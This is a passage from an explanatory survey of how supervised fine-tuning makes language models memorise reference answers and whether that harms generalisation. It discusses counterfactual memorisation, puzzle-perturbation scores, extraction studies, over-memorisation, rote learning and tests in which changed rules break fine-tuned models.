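A loss gap can't show whether a model has memorised wording or failed to learn the rule. If the held-out reference is "At 10:55." and the model has learned to open with "It", the loss on that reference will be high even when the model answers "It arrives at 10:55." A model could therefore have a wide gap even if it gives the correct time for every new train.

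### Training with and without the example

Counterfactual memorisation compares models that trained on an example with models that didn't. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it from a definition that Feldman had proposed in 2020 for classification. For a training example $x$,

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid x \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid x \text{ left out}]$$

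Here $M(x)$ is a measure of a model's performance on $x$, and each average runs over models trained on different random subsets of the data. If models that saw the train example give its reference a probability of 0.9 on average, and models that didn't see it give 0.7, the score is 0.2. An extraction test would probably count the reference as memorised, although models that didn't see the example already give it most of that probability.

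This is the cleanest definition because it directly measures dependence on the example. Both sides of the subtraction use the same sentence, so a sentence doesn't count as more memorised just because it is easy to predict, and nobody has to find matching held-out sentences.

This definition also requires the most computation. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so any one document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. The same set of models can score every document, but training 400 of them was practical only because they were small, at about 112 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues rejected the definition for large models because it requires too much computation, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*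 (2026) proposes a metric intended to require less. Fine-tuning makes the full method more practical because the datasets are smaller and every run can start from the same base model. Sharing a base model also means that anything learned in pretraining affects both averages equally.

This measure can miss memorisation of repeated text. Zhang and colleagues found scores around 0.036 for stock-market articles that followed a template and differed mainly in the company and the figures, while a report printed in capital letters scored 0.65. If a fine-tuning dataset contains the same train question and answer 50 times, leaving out one copy will change almost nothing, so the score will be near zero even if the model recites the answer. Leaving out all 50 copies together fixes this.

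The result also depends on the measure $M$. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding text, which treats wording and content alike. For the train question, researchers could instead score the exact wording and the arrival time separately. Suppose models that saw the example produce the exact reference 90% of the time and the right arrival time, in any wording, 99% of the time. Models that didn't see it produce the exact reference 10% of the time and the right arrival time 98% of the time. The differences give memorisation scores of 0.8 for the sentence and 0.01 for the arrival time. The models that saw the example have memorised its phrasing, but seeing it barely improved their accuracy on the arrival time. This comparison is relevant to the criticism of SFT because it separates surface wording from the ability to get the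 answer right.

### Changing the question

An approach that needs fewer resources is to change the problem slightly and see whether the model still solves it. If the departure moves from 14:10 to 14:20, the arrival moves from 15:45 to 15:55, but a model that has only stored an answer will still give 15:45.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a score using knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. For example, A says, "B is a knave," and B says, "We are both knights." The only consistent solution is that A is a knight and B is a knave. If B instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," then A is the knave and B is the knight. A program can generate such puzzles, make small changes that alter the solution, and compute the new answer.

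Their score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the consistency ratio, which is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change. If a model solves 95 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 60 of those 95 when they change, the score is

$$0.95 \times \left(1 - \frac{60}{95}\right) = 0.35$$

The model solves 35 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form. A low score is a good sign only if accuracy is high. A model that solves just 10 of the 100 puzzles, and fails 5 of those after a change, scores 0.05.

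Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two models current in 2024, Llama3-8B for 50 epochs and GPT-4o-mini for 5, usually on 1,000 puzzles of a given size. GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all of its training puzzles. On training puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score reached about 0.5 under several kinds of change. Changes to the logic caused more failures than changes to names or phrasing. *Logic-RL*, a 2025 study of reinforcement learning (RL) on logic puzzles, used the same score to compare SFT with RL. It changed the puzzles by altering one person's statement or reordering the statements.

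A model can earn a positive score without memorising anything. If it solves each puzzle with probability $a$, and its success on the changed version is independent of its success on the original, the expected score is $a(1-a)$. A solver that is right 60% of the time would score 0.24 on puzzles it had never seen. But $a(1-a)$ never exceeds 0.25, so this kind of unreliability can't explain a score of 0.5. Xie and colleagues also found higher scores on training puzzles than on test puzzles, which is more direct evidence that exposure mattered.

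The changed puzzle must also be as hard as the original. When Xie and colleagues reversed the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero and Llama3-8B's score rose to about 0.8. They suggest the model may have learned elsewhere to associate knights with honesty. If so, it failed because of its pretraining rather than because it had memorised the training puzzles.

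Another limitation is that the score counts every failure the same way. For the 14:20 train, an answer of 15:45 would suggest that the model had recalled its training answer, while 16:05 would suggest an arithmetic mistake in the addition. Recording whether the model repeats its training answer would distinguish the two.

### What fine-tuned models reproduce

Studies find that fine-tuned models memorise much more on some tasks than on others. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports on T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on five tasks. The researchers gave it the opening of a training input, usually the first 50 tokens, and used plagiarism-detection software to check whether its output resembled the rest of any training input. The table shows the share of 10,000 tests in which the software found a match.

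| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 13.98% | 22.33% |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% |
| Classifying film reviews | 0.78% | 0.80% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Translation | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Zeng and colleagues trained two models on the same customer reviews of clothing to check that differences in memorisation came from the task and not just the data. The model that learned to summarise the reviews reproduced more of them than the one that learned to label them positive or negative. They attribute this to how much of the input each task uses. A few words are often enough to classify a review, while a summary must cover most of its content.

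The increases are less dramatic than they look. Of the 8.35-point rise for summarisation, only 0.65 points came from exact copies. Another 5.76 points came from passages that were counted as paraphrases but that a second program scored as probably not paraphrases. These figures also measure recall of the inputs, such as news articles, whereas the complaint about SFT is about the reference answers.

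Slack and Al Moubayed tested exact reproduction in larger models, with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each for up to 8 epochs on at most 5,000 examples, then supplied 12 to 20 tokens from an example and checked whether the model produced the next 20. Without any countermeasure, Pythia 12B reproduced 17.7% of samples for question answering, 22.5% for summarisation and 25.3% for general instructions. Larger models reproduced more, with averages over these three groups of 12.2% for Pythia 2.8B, 21.8% for Pythia 12B and 25.7% for Llama3 70B.

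Some of this must also be text from the prompts. One of the question-answering datasets, PubMedQA, has only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers, so 20 tokens from one of its examples can't all come from the answer. The rates therefore don't measure the share of reference answers that a model has stored. They are more useful for comparing runs. Slack and Al Moubayed found that much of the memorisation happened in the first few epochs, often before performance on held-out data had peaked. Samples that a model would later reproduce exactly tended to have high n-gram scores an epoch earlier, so partial copying is a useful warning sign.

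Which parameters are trained also affects memorisation. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which training only the output head led to more memorisation than training small adapter modules inserted into the network. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference* cites more recent evidence that LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, may also reduce memorisation. Slack and Al Moubayed updated only the top layers of Llama3 8B. Updating more layers led to less partial copying in the first few epochs but more in later ones, so a comparison after one epoch could rank the methods in the opposite order to a comparison after eight.

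### Text memorised before fine-tuning

Any extraction test can count matches that fine-tuning did not cause. In the table of T5 results, the summarisation model matched its training articles in 22.33% of tests, but the base model had already matched them in 13.98% before any fine-tuning. Some of the articles may have been in the pretraining data, and some continuations may have been predictable. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for at most the difference of 8.35 percentage points.

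Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning doesn't always show what it memorised during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can also bring out text that the model had already memorised but would not produce. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models trained to behave as assistants reproduced little text from copyrighted books until further fine-tuning led them to produce long passages word for word. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B could already reproduce much of the same material. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), researchers had previously fine-tuned ChatGPT and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that came from its earlier training, not from the fine-tuning data.

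A before-and-after comparison starting from the assistant model would attribute all of this text to the new fine-tuning. Starting from the base model would avoid some of this error, but a base model can also hold text that a particular prompt doesn't elicit. Using reference answers written after the pretraining data was collected is safer, as is fine-tuning the same starting model with and without the example. Even a new reference helps little when the answer is "It arrives at 15:45.", because so many similar sentences already exist.

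### When the measures disagree

The same model can count as having memorised an answer by one measure but not by another. In the table, the changed question is about the 09:20 train, and the counterfactual score compares models trained with and without one copy of the 14:10 example.

| What the model does | Reproduces the reference? | Counterfactual score | Solves the changed question? |
|---|---|---|---|
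| Works out the time and would have used this wording anyway | Yes | Near 0 | Yes |
| Answers "At 15:45." to every question about a train | No | High for the time, if models without the example get it wrong | No |
| Recites an answer that appeared 50 times in training | Yes | Near 0 | No |
| Recites the exact training sentence but can work out other times | Yes | High for the wording, near 0 for the time | Yes |

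The model that answers "At 15:45." to everything would pass an extraction test as free of memorisation, although it has learned nothing but a single time of day. The same test would fail the model that recites one sentence and works out the others, even though that model would be useful to a traveller.

Xie and colleagues found this mixture of recall and ability in practice. As fine-tuning continued, their models' memorisation scores on training puzzles rose, but so did their accuracy on unseen puzzles. The models also failed the changed versions of a smaller share of the training puzzles they solved. The score can still rise in this case because it is the share of training puzzles solved multiplied by the share of those failed after a change. A model scores 0.27 if it solves 30% of its training puzzles and fails the changed versions of 90% of those. If it later solves 95% and fails the changed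 versions of 55% of those, its score rises to 0.52, but it also solves both versions of about 43 puzzles per hundred, up from 3.

The improvement carried over to puzzles of other sizes. Xie and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers as references. It then solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from close to zero.

In a further experiment, every training answer was wrong because at least one person's role had been switched. Llama3-8B still improved on unseen puzzles, which it couldn't have done by reciting training answers. The wrong answers usually had some of the roles right, and the model may have learned from those. GPT-4o-mini, the more capable of the two, did not improve when all of its training answers for five-person puzzles were wrong, but it did when no more than half of them were.

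## Whether memorising an answer prevents generalising from it

Memorising training answers doesn't always prevent a model from generalising, though critics of SFT often assume that the more of those answers a model has memorised, the less it can have learned from them. Some models recite a text perfectly but fail simple questions about it. Others memorise their training answers and still solve new problems as well as they did before. In one set of experiments, learning facts by rote made it easier to teach a model to use them.

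### Steady accuracy, worsening fit

After enough epochs, a model can become much worse at predicting unseen reference answers without becoming worse at the task. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this stage over-memorisation in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*. They measure how well the model predicts unseen references using perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every reference token with certainty, while a perplexity of 16 means it gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/16.

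Most of their experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 or 100,000 worked solutions from MetaMathQA, whose problems derive from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They tested the model on GSM8K problems held out of training. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which scales each update to the parameters. With LoRA and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, test perplexity fell at first and then climbed, while accuracy stayed roughly level. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, perplexity was still fairly low after 10 epochs, but it reached about 16 in a run of 20 epochs, with accuracy still above 70%. At $2 \times 10^{-6}$, the model hadn't memorised its training data after 10 epochs.

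Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, reached this stage sooner than LoRA, and its perplexity began rising at about the third epoch. Larger models also reached it sooner. Ruan and colleagues found the same pattern on programming problems and open-ended instructions, using separate training sets of 10,000 examples. The win rate in the table is how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to a fixed competitor's, adjusted for length.

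| Epoch | Programming: perplexity | Programming: accuracy | Instructions: perplexity | Instructions: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 37.8% | 4.67 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.82 | 47.0% | 2.95 | 7.6% |
| 6 | 2.58 | 50.6% | 6.67 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 4.08 | 50.6% | 21.88 | 10.8% |

On programming, the fit to the references was best before any fine-tuning and got worse even as accuracy rose by nearly 13 points. A fourth test, on the science questions of GPQA, is less informative because the model had no accuracy above chance to lose. Perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5 between epochs 2 and 10 while accuracy went from 21.6% to 25.0%, and guessing among the four options would also score 25%.

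Accuracy can stay the same while perplexity rises, because a correct answer may be worded differently from the held-out reference. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers every train question with "It arrives at" and the right time, so its accuracy on these questions is perfect. For the 09:20 train, the held-out reference is "The arrival time is 10:55." If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is about 4.6. Even if it gives each of the seven remaining tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the sentence is 1.95, compared with 1.20 if "The" had a probability of 0.5.

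Ruan and colleagues attribute the climb to the gradient that lowers the probability of every token except the reference. They also observe that the tokens that were unlikely under a normally trained model were still the unlikely ones after over-memorisation, but their probabilities had fallen much further. This would be expected if most of these tokens occur where a solution could have continued in several ways. If one token in five accounted for all of a perplexity of 16, those tokens would have an average probability of only about one in a million.

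### What the extra epochs cost

Ruan and colleagues also looked for harm that GSM8K accuracy would not show. They compared the same LoRA run after 3 epochs and after 10, when test perplexity was about 4.5 times as high.

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K accuracy with an extra opening sentence | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six other problem sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
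| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Variety of phrasing | 47.7 | 37.7 |

The extra sentences were neutral, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." They lowered the later model's score by 4.0 points on average and the earlier model's by 1.5. The GSM8K test set has about 1,300 problems, so the margin of error on each score is more than a point, and the comparison involves only one pair of checkpoints. The results suggest a slight dependence on the exact prompt.

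The drop on other problem sets is also small, and nearly half of it comes from the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Those questions have four options, so both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the scoring program didn't accept the format of many answers. On the remaining five sets, the average fell by 1.2 points.

The timing of the accuracy losses is another reason to doubt that over-memorisation caused them. In a run with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, average accuracy on the other problem sets fell by 2.6 points from epoch 1 to epoch 2, when validation perplexity was lowest, and was no lower at epoch 10. Over-memorisation can't explain this loss because it began after the loss had occurred. The LoRA run fits the explanation better, because its accuracy on the other sets fell by 0.8 points from epoch 1 to epoch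 2 and by another 2.7 points by epoch 9.

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its success rate. The later model was more overconfident, and most of its answers had a confidence above 0.9. But Ruan and colleagues defined confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. When asked the time, a model that always opens with "It" would therefore look more confident than one that varies its opening, even if both assigned the same probability to the time itself.

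The clearest harm is a loss of variety. A second measure of variety, based on how similar the responses are in meaning, fell by between 28% and 51% in all six comparisons, which covered three base models and two training methods. This loss also had a practical effect, as the earlier model was more likely to solve a GSM8K problem at least once when the models made three or more attempts at each. Khan and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared SFT with RL.

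### Learning by rote first

An over-memorised model keeps an ability it already had. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) asked in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* whether a model could first learn something by rote and only afterwards learn to use it.

They had GPT-4 invent 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and that person's mother, or a book and its author. In the first phase, the model read each pair for 20 epochs, with the names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". In the second phase, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for only some of the pairs. They then asked the model about the pairs using ten other wordings of the question.

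After the rote phase alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right name 36% of the time. A second phase, of one epoch on 50 pairs per relation with a single wording of the question, raised this to 76%. This scoring was lenient, counting an answer as right if the name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. The average probability of the right name under new wordings was much lower, rising from about 0 to 0.17. With the wording used in training, it rose from 0.18 to 0.79 for pairs left out of the second phase. Unrelated questions about the same people didn't become more likely to produce the name, so the model hadn't just learned to say "Cody Ross" whenever it saw "Gene Finley". Eight models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, all improved in the second phase.

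More thorough memorisation led to better generalisation. For book-author pairs, 3 epochs of rote learning followed by one epoch on 50 pairs gave 35% accuracy with new wordings. Accuracy rose to 89% with 6 epochs of rote learning and 98% with 10. After 10 epochs of rote learning, a single pair and a single question were enough to reach 75%, although the second phase took eight epochs.

Wu and colleagues also compared learning by rote first with ordinary SFT on the questions. With one wording of the question and an equal number of training tokens, learning by rote first gave far higher accuracy. With ten wordings, both methods reached about 90%, but the rote method used half as many tokens. Some of the advantage comes from the shorter text, because a one-token link between two names can be repeated many more times than a full question for the same number of tokens.

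Their evidence that rote learning also helps reasoning is weaker. They trained the model on pairs linking a mother to her child and the child to a university, then asked it for the university of the mother's child. Accuracy was 14% after 0, 5, 10 or 15 epochs of rote learning on the first relation, and 36% after 20. On a multiple-choice version of the same test, accuracy stayed between 13% and 16% from 5 to 20 epochs.

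The result concerns new wordings of a question about a fact the model has already stored. Invented names follow no rule, so no amount of training would let the model work out a new character's mother. The meaning the model attaches to a stored pair is also easy to change. After a model memorised 100 pairs of mothers and children, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50 of the pairs with a prompt about abuse. It then made the same accusation of abuse about the other 50 pairs, while still answering the original question correctly.

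### Stored but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a model could memorise facts and still hardly be able to use them. They wrote biographies of 100,000 fictional people from templates. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in six sentences that always came in the same order. They pretrained small models on only these biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and then asked the same questions about the other half.

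The models had memorised the biographies, and predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. With full fine-tuning, they also learned to answer nearly every question about the people in the fine-tuning set. But a model that had seen each person's biography in only one wording answered 9.7% of questions about everyone else. Varying the pretraining text helped, but more parameters and more passes through the data didn't.

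| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on people not in the fine-tuning questions |
|---|---|
| One wording, one sentence order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, one sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's facts from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one wording and one order, the classifier could name the employer at most 2.4% of the time until just before the employer appeared, when its accuracy jumped to over 99%. The model had learned roughly that someone with this birth date, university and subject works at this company, so it needed the preceding sentences to find the employer, and a question that contains only the person's name doesn't supply them. When the model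 had been trained on five shuffled wordings, the classifier could name the employer almost every time as soon as the model had read the name.

Shuffling the sentences helped so much because, when the employer comes first, the model can't predict it from the birth date and has to connect it with the name. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy also improved for those with a single biography, so the model had learned a way of storing facts that it applied to them too.

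These failures came from pretraining, and later fine-tuning couldn't fix them. Mixing the questions into pretraining prevented them, even when each biography had only one wording. A model pretrained on all the biographies together with questions about half the people answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly.

### Whether the two results conflict

Wu and colleagues' models could use facts they had learned in a single form, while Allen-Zhu and Li's mostly could not. The difference may lie in what the model had to rely on when it memorised the fact. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", only the name and the token come before the answer, so the model has to connect the answer with the name. In a fixed biography, four other facts come between the name and the employer, and the model can connect the employer with those instead. Allen-Zhu and Li's results support this explanation,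 since the birth date always came straight after the name and was the easiest fact to retrieve, with 33% accuracy.

That is still far below what Wu and colleagues report, so position can't fully explain the difference. Their models had already been through ordinary pretraining and could presumably answer questions about mothers and authors beforehand, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's were trained only on biographies. One experiment also used 500 pairs and the other 600,000 facts. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

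The two results are therefore compatible, and SFT shares features with both experiments. It starts from a model with broad pretraining, as Wu and colleagues' experiments did. But a long reference answer resembles a fixed biography, because teacher forcing gives the model all the earlier sentences before it predicts the next one. If a reference lists six facts about a medicine, the model might learn to predict the sixth from the other five and then fail when a user asks for it alone, though neither experiment tested this.

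### Training examples that a model never learns

Models can also fail to memorise their training examples. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested fine-tuned models on their own training examples after the training loss had levelled off. Across ten datasets, the models had failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the examples.

Xue and colleagues tested the model with multiple-choice questions rather than asking it to produce the reference answer. Each question offered the reference as the correct option alongside plausible wrong ones, and an example counted as unlearned if the model never picked the correct option in five attempts. With four options, random guessing would also miss all five times on about 24% of examples. However, they report that the unlearned examples were stable across random seeds, which suggests that the model consistently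 preferred a wrong option.

Multiple choice was a new format for the model, so a failure doesn't prove that it hadn't memorised the reference. It might have been able to recite the reference but not recognise it among alternatives, much as the biography models could complete a biography but not answer a question about it. The 15.3% better describes the share of training answers that the model couldn't use in a different format.

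Xue and colleagues attribute these failures to five causes.

| Cause | Share of unlearned examples |
|---|---|
| The base model lacks the necessary background knowledge | 18.7% |
| Later training overwrites earlier examples | 17.4% |
| Training is too short for rare or complicated examples | 14.6% |
| Similar prompts in the training data have conflicting answers | 14.1% |
| The reference contradicts what the model learned in pretraining | 13.2% |

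The shares add up to 78%, so the other 22% of failures are unexplained. Failures caused by missing knowledge were especially hard to fix by repeating the training examples. On a set of medical questions, training for 10 epochs instead of 2 raised the share of learned examples only from 65.3% to 66.8%. Further pretraining on background documents, followed by the same SFT, raised it to 82.1%. Results for law, technology and finance were similar. But when Xue and colleagues further pretrained OLMo 2 7B, its scores fell on all six general benchmarks they used.

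Overwriting depends on the order of the training data. In a summarisation experiment, the overlap between the model's summaries and the references was 0.41 for the first tenth of the training data and 0.61 for the last. Shuffling the data and returning more often to examples that the model had started to forget raised the overlap for the first tenth to 0.53.

Four of the five causes would still apply if every prompt had ten references. The fifth, conflicting answers, is more closely related to the number of references per prompt, and extra references could make it worse. Xue and colleagues count two similar prompts as conflicting when their answers take different positions, even if both answers are correct. They kept such pairs in the data but put the two prompts in separate batches, so that the model didn't train on both in the same step.

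### Which memorisation predicts failure

How much a model has memorised is a poor guide to how it will handle new prompts. Llama-3.1-8B scored a point or two lower on other mathematics problems after over-memorising solutions, while a model that had memorised biographies was unable to answer nine questions in ten. The mathematics model could still work out a solution from the new problem, whatever it had memorised about the old ones, but the biography model needed sentences that weren't in the question.

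Memorisation therefore predicts poor generalisation when the model can produce the answer only from the text that surrounded it in training. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing the question, as Xie and colleagues did with their logic puzzles. Loss on held-out references doesn't reveal it, although a sharp rise indicates that repeated samples will be similar. The number of epochs isn't a reliable sign either, because repeated passes over long reasoning traces can improve results on new problems.

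What a model could do before it memorised an answer may matter more than the memorisation itself. Ruan and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues (2025) that links a fine-tuned model's generalisation to its accuracy on training problems before it has memorised their solutions. One possible reason is that the gradient from an example shrinks towards zero once the model can recite the answer. This matters little if the model can already add 95 minutes to 14:10 when it begins to recite "It arrives at 15:45." But if it memorises the sentence first, it would have to learn the addition from other train problems whose answers it hadn't yet memorised.

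## Reworded prompts, changed rules and harder versions of the trained task

Models fine-tuned on one answer per prompt can often still do the task when the prompt is reworded, but they can fail completely when the prompt changes a rule that was the same in every training example. In one experiment, further SFT cut a model's accuracy at following street directions from 81% to about 1% on prompts that called for turns such as "right" instead of compass directions such as "northwest". Much of this failure comes from training on prompts that never varied, and on simple puzzles researchers have largely fixed it while keeping one answer per prompt.

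### Rewording the question

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested commercial models on reworded questions, using OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services. They trained each model for up to 30 epochs on questions with one wording and one short answer each. One set covered 50 facts from September 2024 news articles, published after the models' training data ended. Another covered 150 facts about 25 invented people, such as their weight and occupation. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the right answer.

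| Model | News, trained question | News, reworded | News, future year | People, trained question | People, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 4% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 10% | 99% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 6% | 91% | 19% |

The two Gemini models in the study never got more than 6% of these training questions right, so their low scores on reworded questions aren't evidence about generalisation.

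All three OpenAI models had the same training pairs, so having one answer per question can't explain why GPT-4o mini did so much better than GPT-4o on reworded questions. The cause is unclear, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service updates each model. The models could recite the training answers after 10 to 20 epochs, but with more repetition their scores on reworded questions kept improving up to 30 epochs.

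Wu, Wu and Zou's rewording test also changed more than the question. They replaced the standing instruction before it and removed the "Question" and "Answer" labels used in every training example, and the missing labels may have caused some of the errors. In one error, GPT-4o had learned that the temperature at the first pitch of a baseball game was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, but answered 93 to the reworded question. Varying the wording in training can help, as it did for ordinary SFT in the rote-learning study by Wu and colleagues.

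For the "future year" column, the questions changed only the year, to a later one, and only a refusal counted as correct. GPT-4o answered "103 degrees" when asked about a game that was still a year away. All the articles came from the same month, so a model could learn every answer without using the year. It also never saw an example where it should decline to answer. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores the date from one that has learned always to answer.

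Rewording an instruction, as opposed to a question about one fact, may not hurt a fine-tuned model's performance. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* tested this on passage relevance, using only one instruction in each training run. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B with one of the training instructions raised average ranking quality from 0.37 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduced the standard deviation across the ten unseen wordings from 0.091 to 0.027. The 4-billion-parameter model also became more consistent. The 8-billion-parameter model was already consistent, and its change was too small to distinguish from zero. Across three model sizes, two training instructions and ten test wordings, fine-tuning improved the score in 58 of 60 comparisons.

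This task had only two possible answers, "Relevant" and "Irrelevant", and they kept the same meaning in every test. A model could therefore ignore the instruction and still do well.

### Using a memorised fact in a new question

Some questions require an inference from a memorised fact. After learning that an invented person weighs 189 pounds, the *FineTuneBench* models were asked whether that person weighs more than 150 pounds, or more than somebody else. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o mini's score on the fixed-number questions from 38% to 45% and GPT-4o's from 57% to 61%, but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 63% to 54%. None of the three scored above 39% on comparisons between people. Both kinds of question have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50% if the answers were evenly split.

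Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found a similar gap in six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on facts from biomedical and academic databases, such as which protein is expressed in embryos (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The models could recite 97% to 99.8% of the facts. But when a question required two facts in sequence, such as which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos, accuracy was only 5% to 18%. Accuracy was 77% to 98% when the question asked what two memorised facts had in common, where the answer is one the model has already memorised for each fact.

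The models had stored the facts even when they failed to use them. Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the thing named in the question from one of its layers to another. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the two-step biomedical questions from 12% to 50%. They picked the most effective layers after seeing the results, so 50% is an upper limit on what this kind of copying could recover.

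A name such as IGFBP3 has hardly any alternative wordings, so suppressing paraphrases is an unlikely cause. Dai and colleagues instead blame the shrinking gradient, which can nearly stop training on a fact before the model can reason with it.

### Changing a rule that training kept fixed

The best-known evidence against SFT comes from tests in which a new rule makes the trained response wrong. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts images, on text and image versions of their card game and navigation task. In the test prompts, the jack, queen and king counted as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10, and left and right turns replaced compass directions.

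Chu and colleagues trained the same SFT checkpoint further with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each and only the training rule. The table shows accuracy under the new rule.

| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
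| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In the card game, the model had up to five attempts at each hand, with feedback from a checking program. The navigation figures are the share of individual steps that match the correct route.

In one failed navigation example, the route began with an instruction to turn right to face northwest. The correct answer under the new rule was "right", but the model answered "northwest", the kind of answer that had been correct in training. Both words were in the prompt, so the model didn't need any sense of direction to answer correctly. A second wrong attempt at a step ends the route, and the example routes all begin with a turn. A model that keeps answering this way might therefore never reach the steps where "forward" is still correct, which could help explain the low score of 1.3%.

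The card result is harder to interpret. The RL model gained only 3.5 points and still failed on 85% of hands. The new rule also both changes the king's value and requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training. The sample test prompt that Chu and colleagues print has the new values in its task description but still has 10 in its description of the output format, which may be a misprint. If the real prompts had the same contradiction, a model that used 10 was following one of its two instructions.

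RL also had a good starting point. The text navigation model could already follow the new rule on 81% of steps, so RL had to preserve and extend an ability that more SFT destroyed. When Chu and colleagues started RL from an image navigation model whose accuracy had fallen below 1%, RL didn't restore it. RL without prior SFT also failed in the card game, because the checker couldn't score the model's long, unstructured responses.

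In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison at many points during SFT. In the card game, accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then declined, while accuracy under the trained rule kept rising. RL recovered some of the loss when it started from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, but it generally didn't exceed the early SFT peak. The gap between the two methods therefore depends partly on when SFT stops. A developer would find it hard to stop at the right time, because the loss on held-out hands under the trained rule kept falling throughout.

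Chu and colleagues attribute the failure to "the fundamental nature of SFT training" rather than to the data. They base this on a run with more varied attempts, including mistakes and the checker's feedback, where accuracy under the new rule still fell. But the king had the same value in all of that run's examples. They also never varied the number of reference answers per prompt, so their experiments can't separate the effect of having one answer from that of having one rule.

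### The frozen-prompt hypothesis

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that models fail on changed rules because the rule was fixed during training. If part of the prompt is identical in every training example, a model can reach the same loss whether it reads that part or ignores it. Suppose every question about train arrival times in a training set includes the sentence "Clocks at the destination show the same time." A model that ignores the sentence still gets every training answer right. If a test prompt puts the destination clocks one hour ahead, that model's answer will be an hour too early, such as 15:45 instead of 16:45. The hypothesis could also apply to the puzzles in which Xie and colleagues made knights lie, since knights had told the truth in every training puzzle.

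To test this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid and can't pull them. Each Sokoban reference answer was a single move (up, down, left or right) from a solver. In the test prompts, they renamed the moves, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4. For the card game, they added rules in which the jack, queen and king all count as 5, or all as 7. With these values, the model has to read the rule but doesn't have to calculate with unfamiliar numbers.

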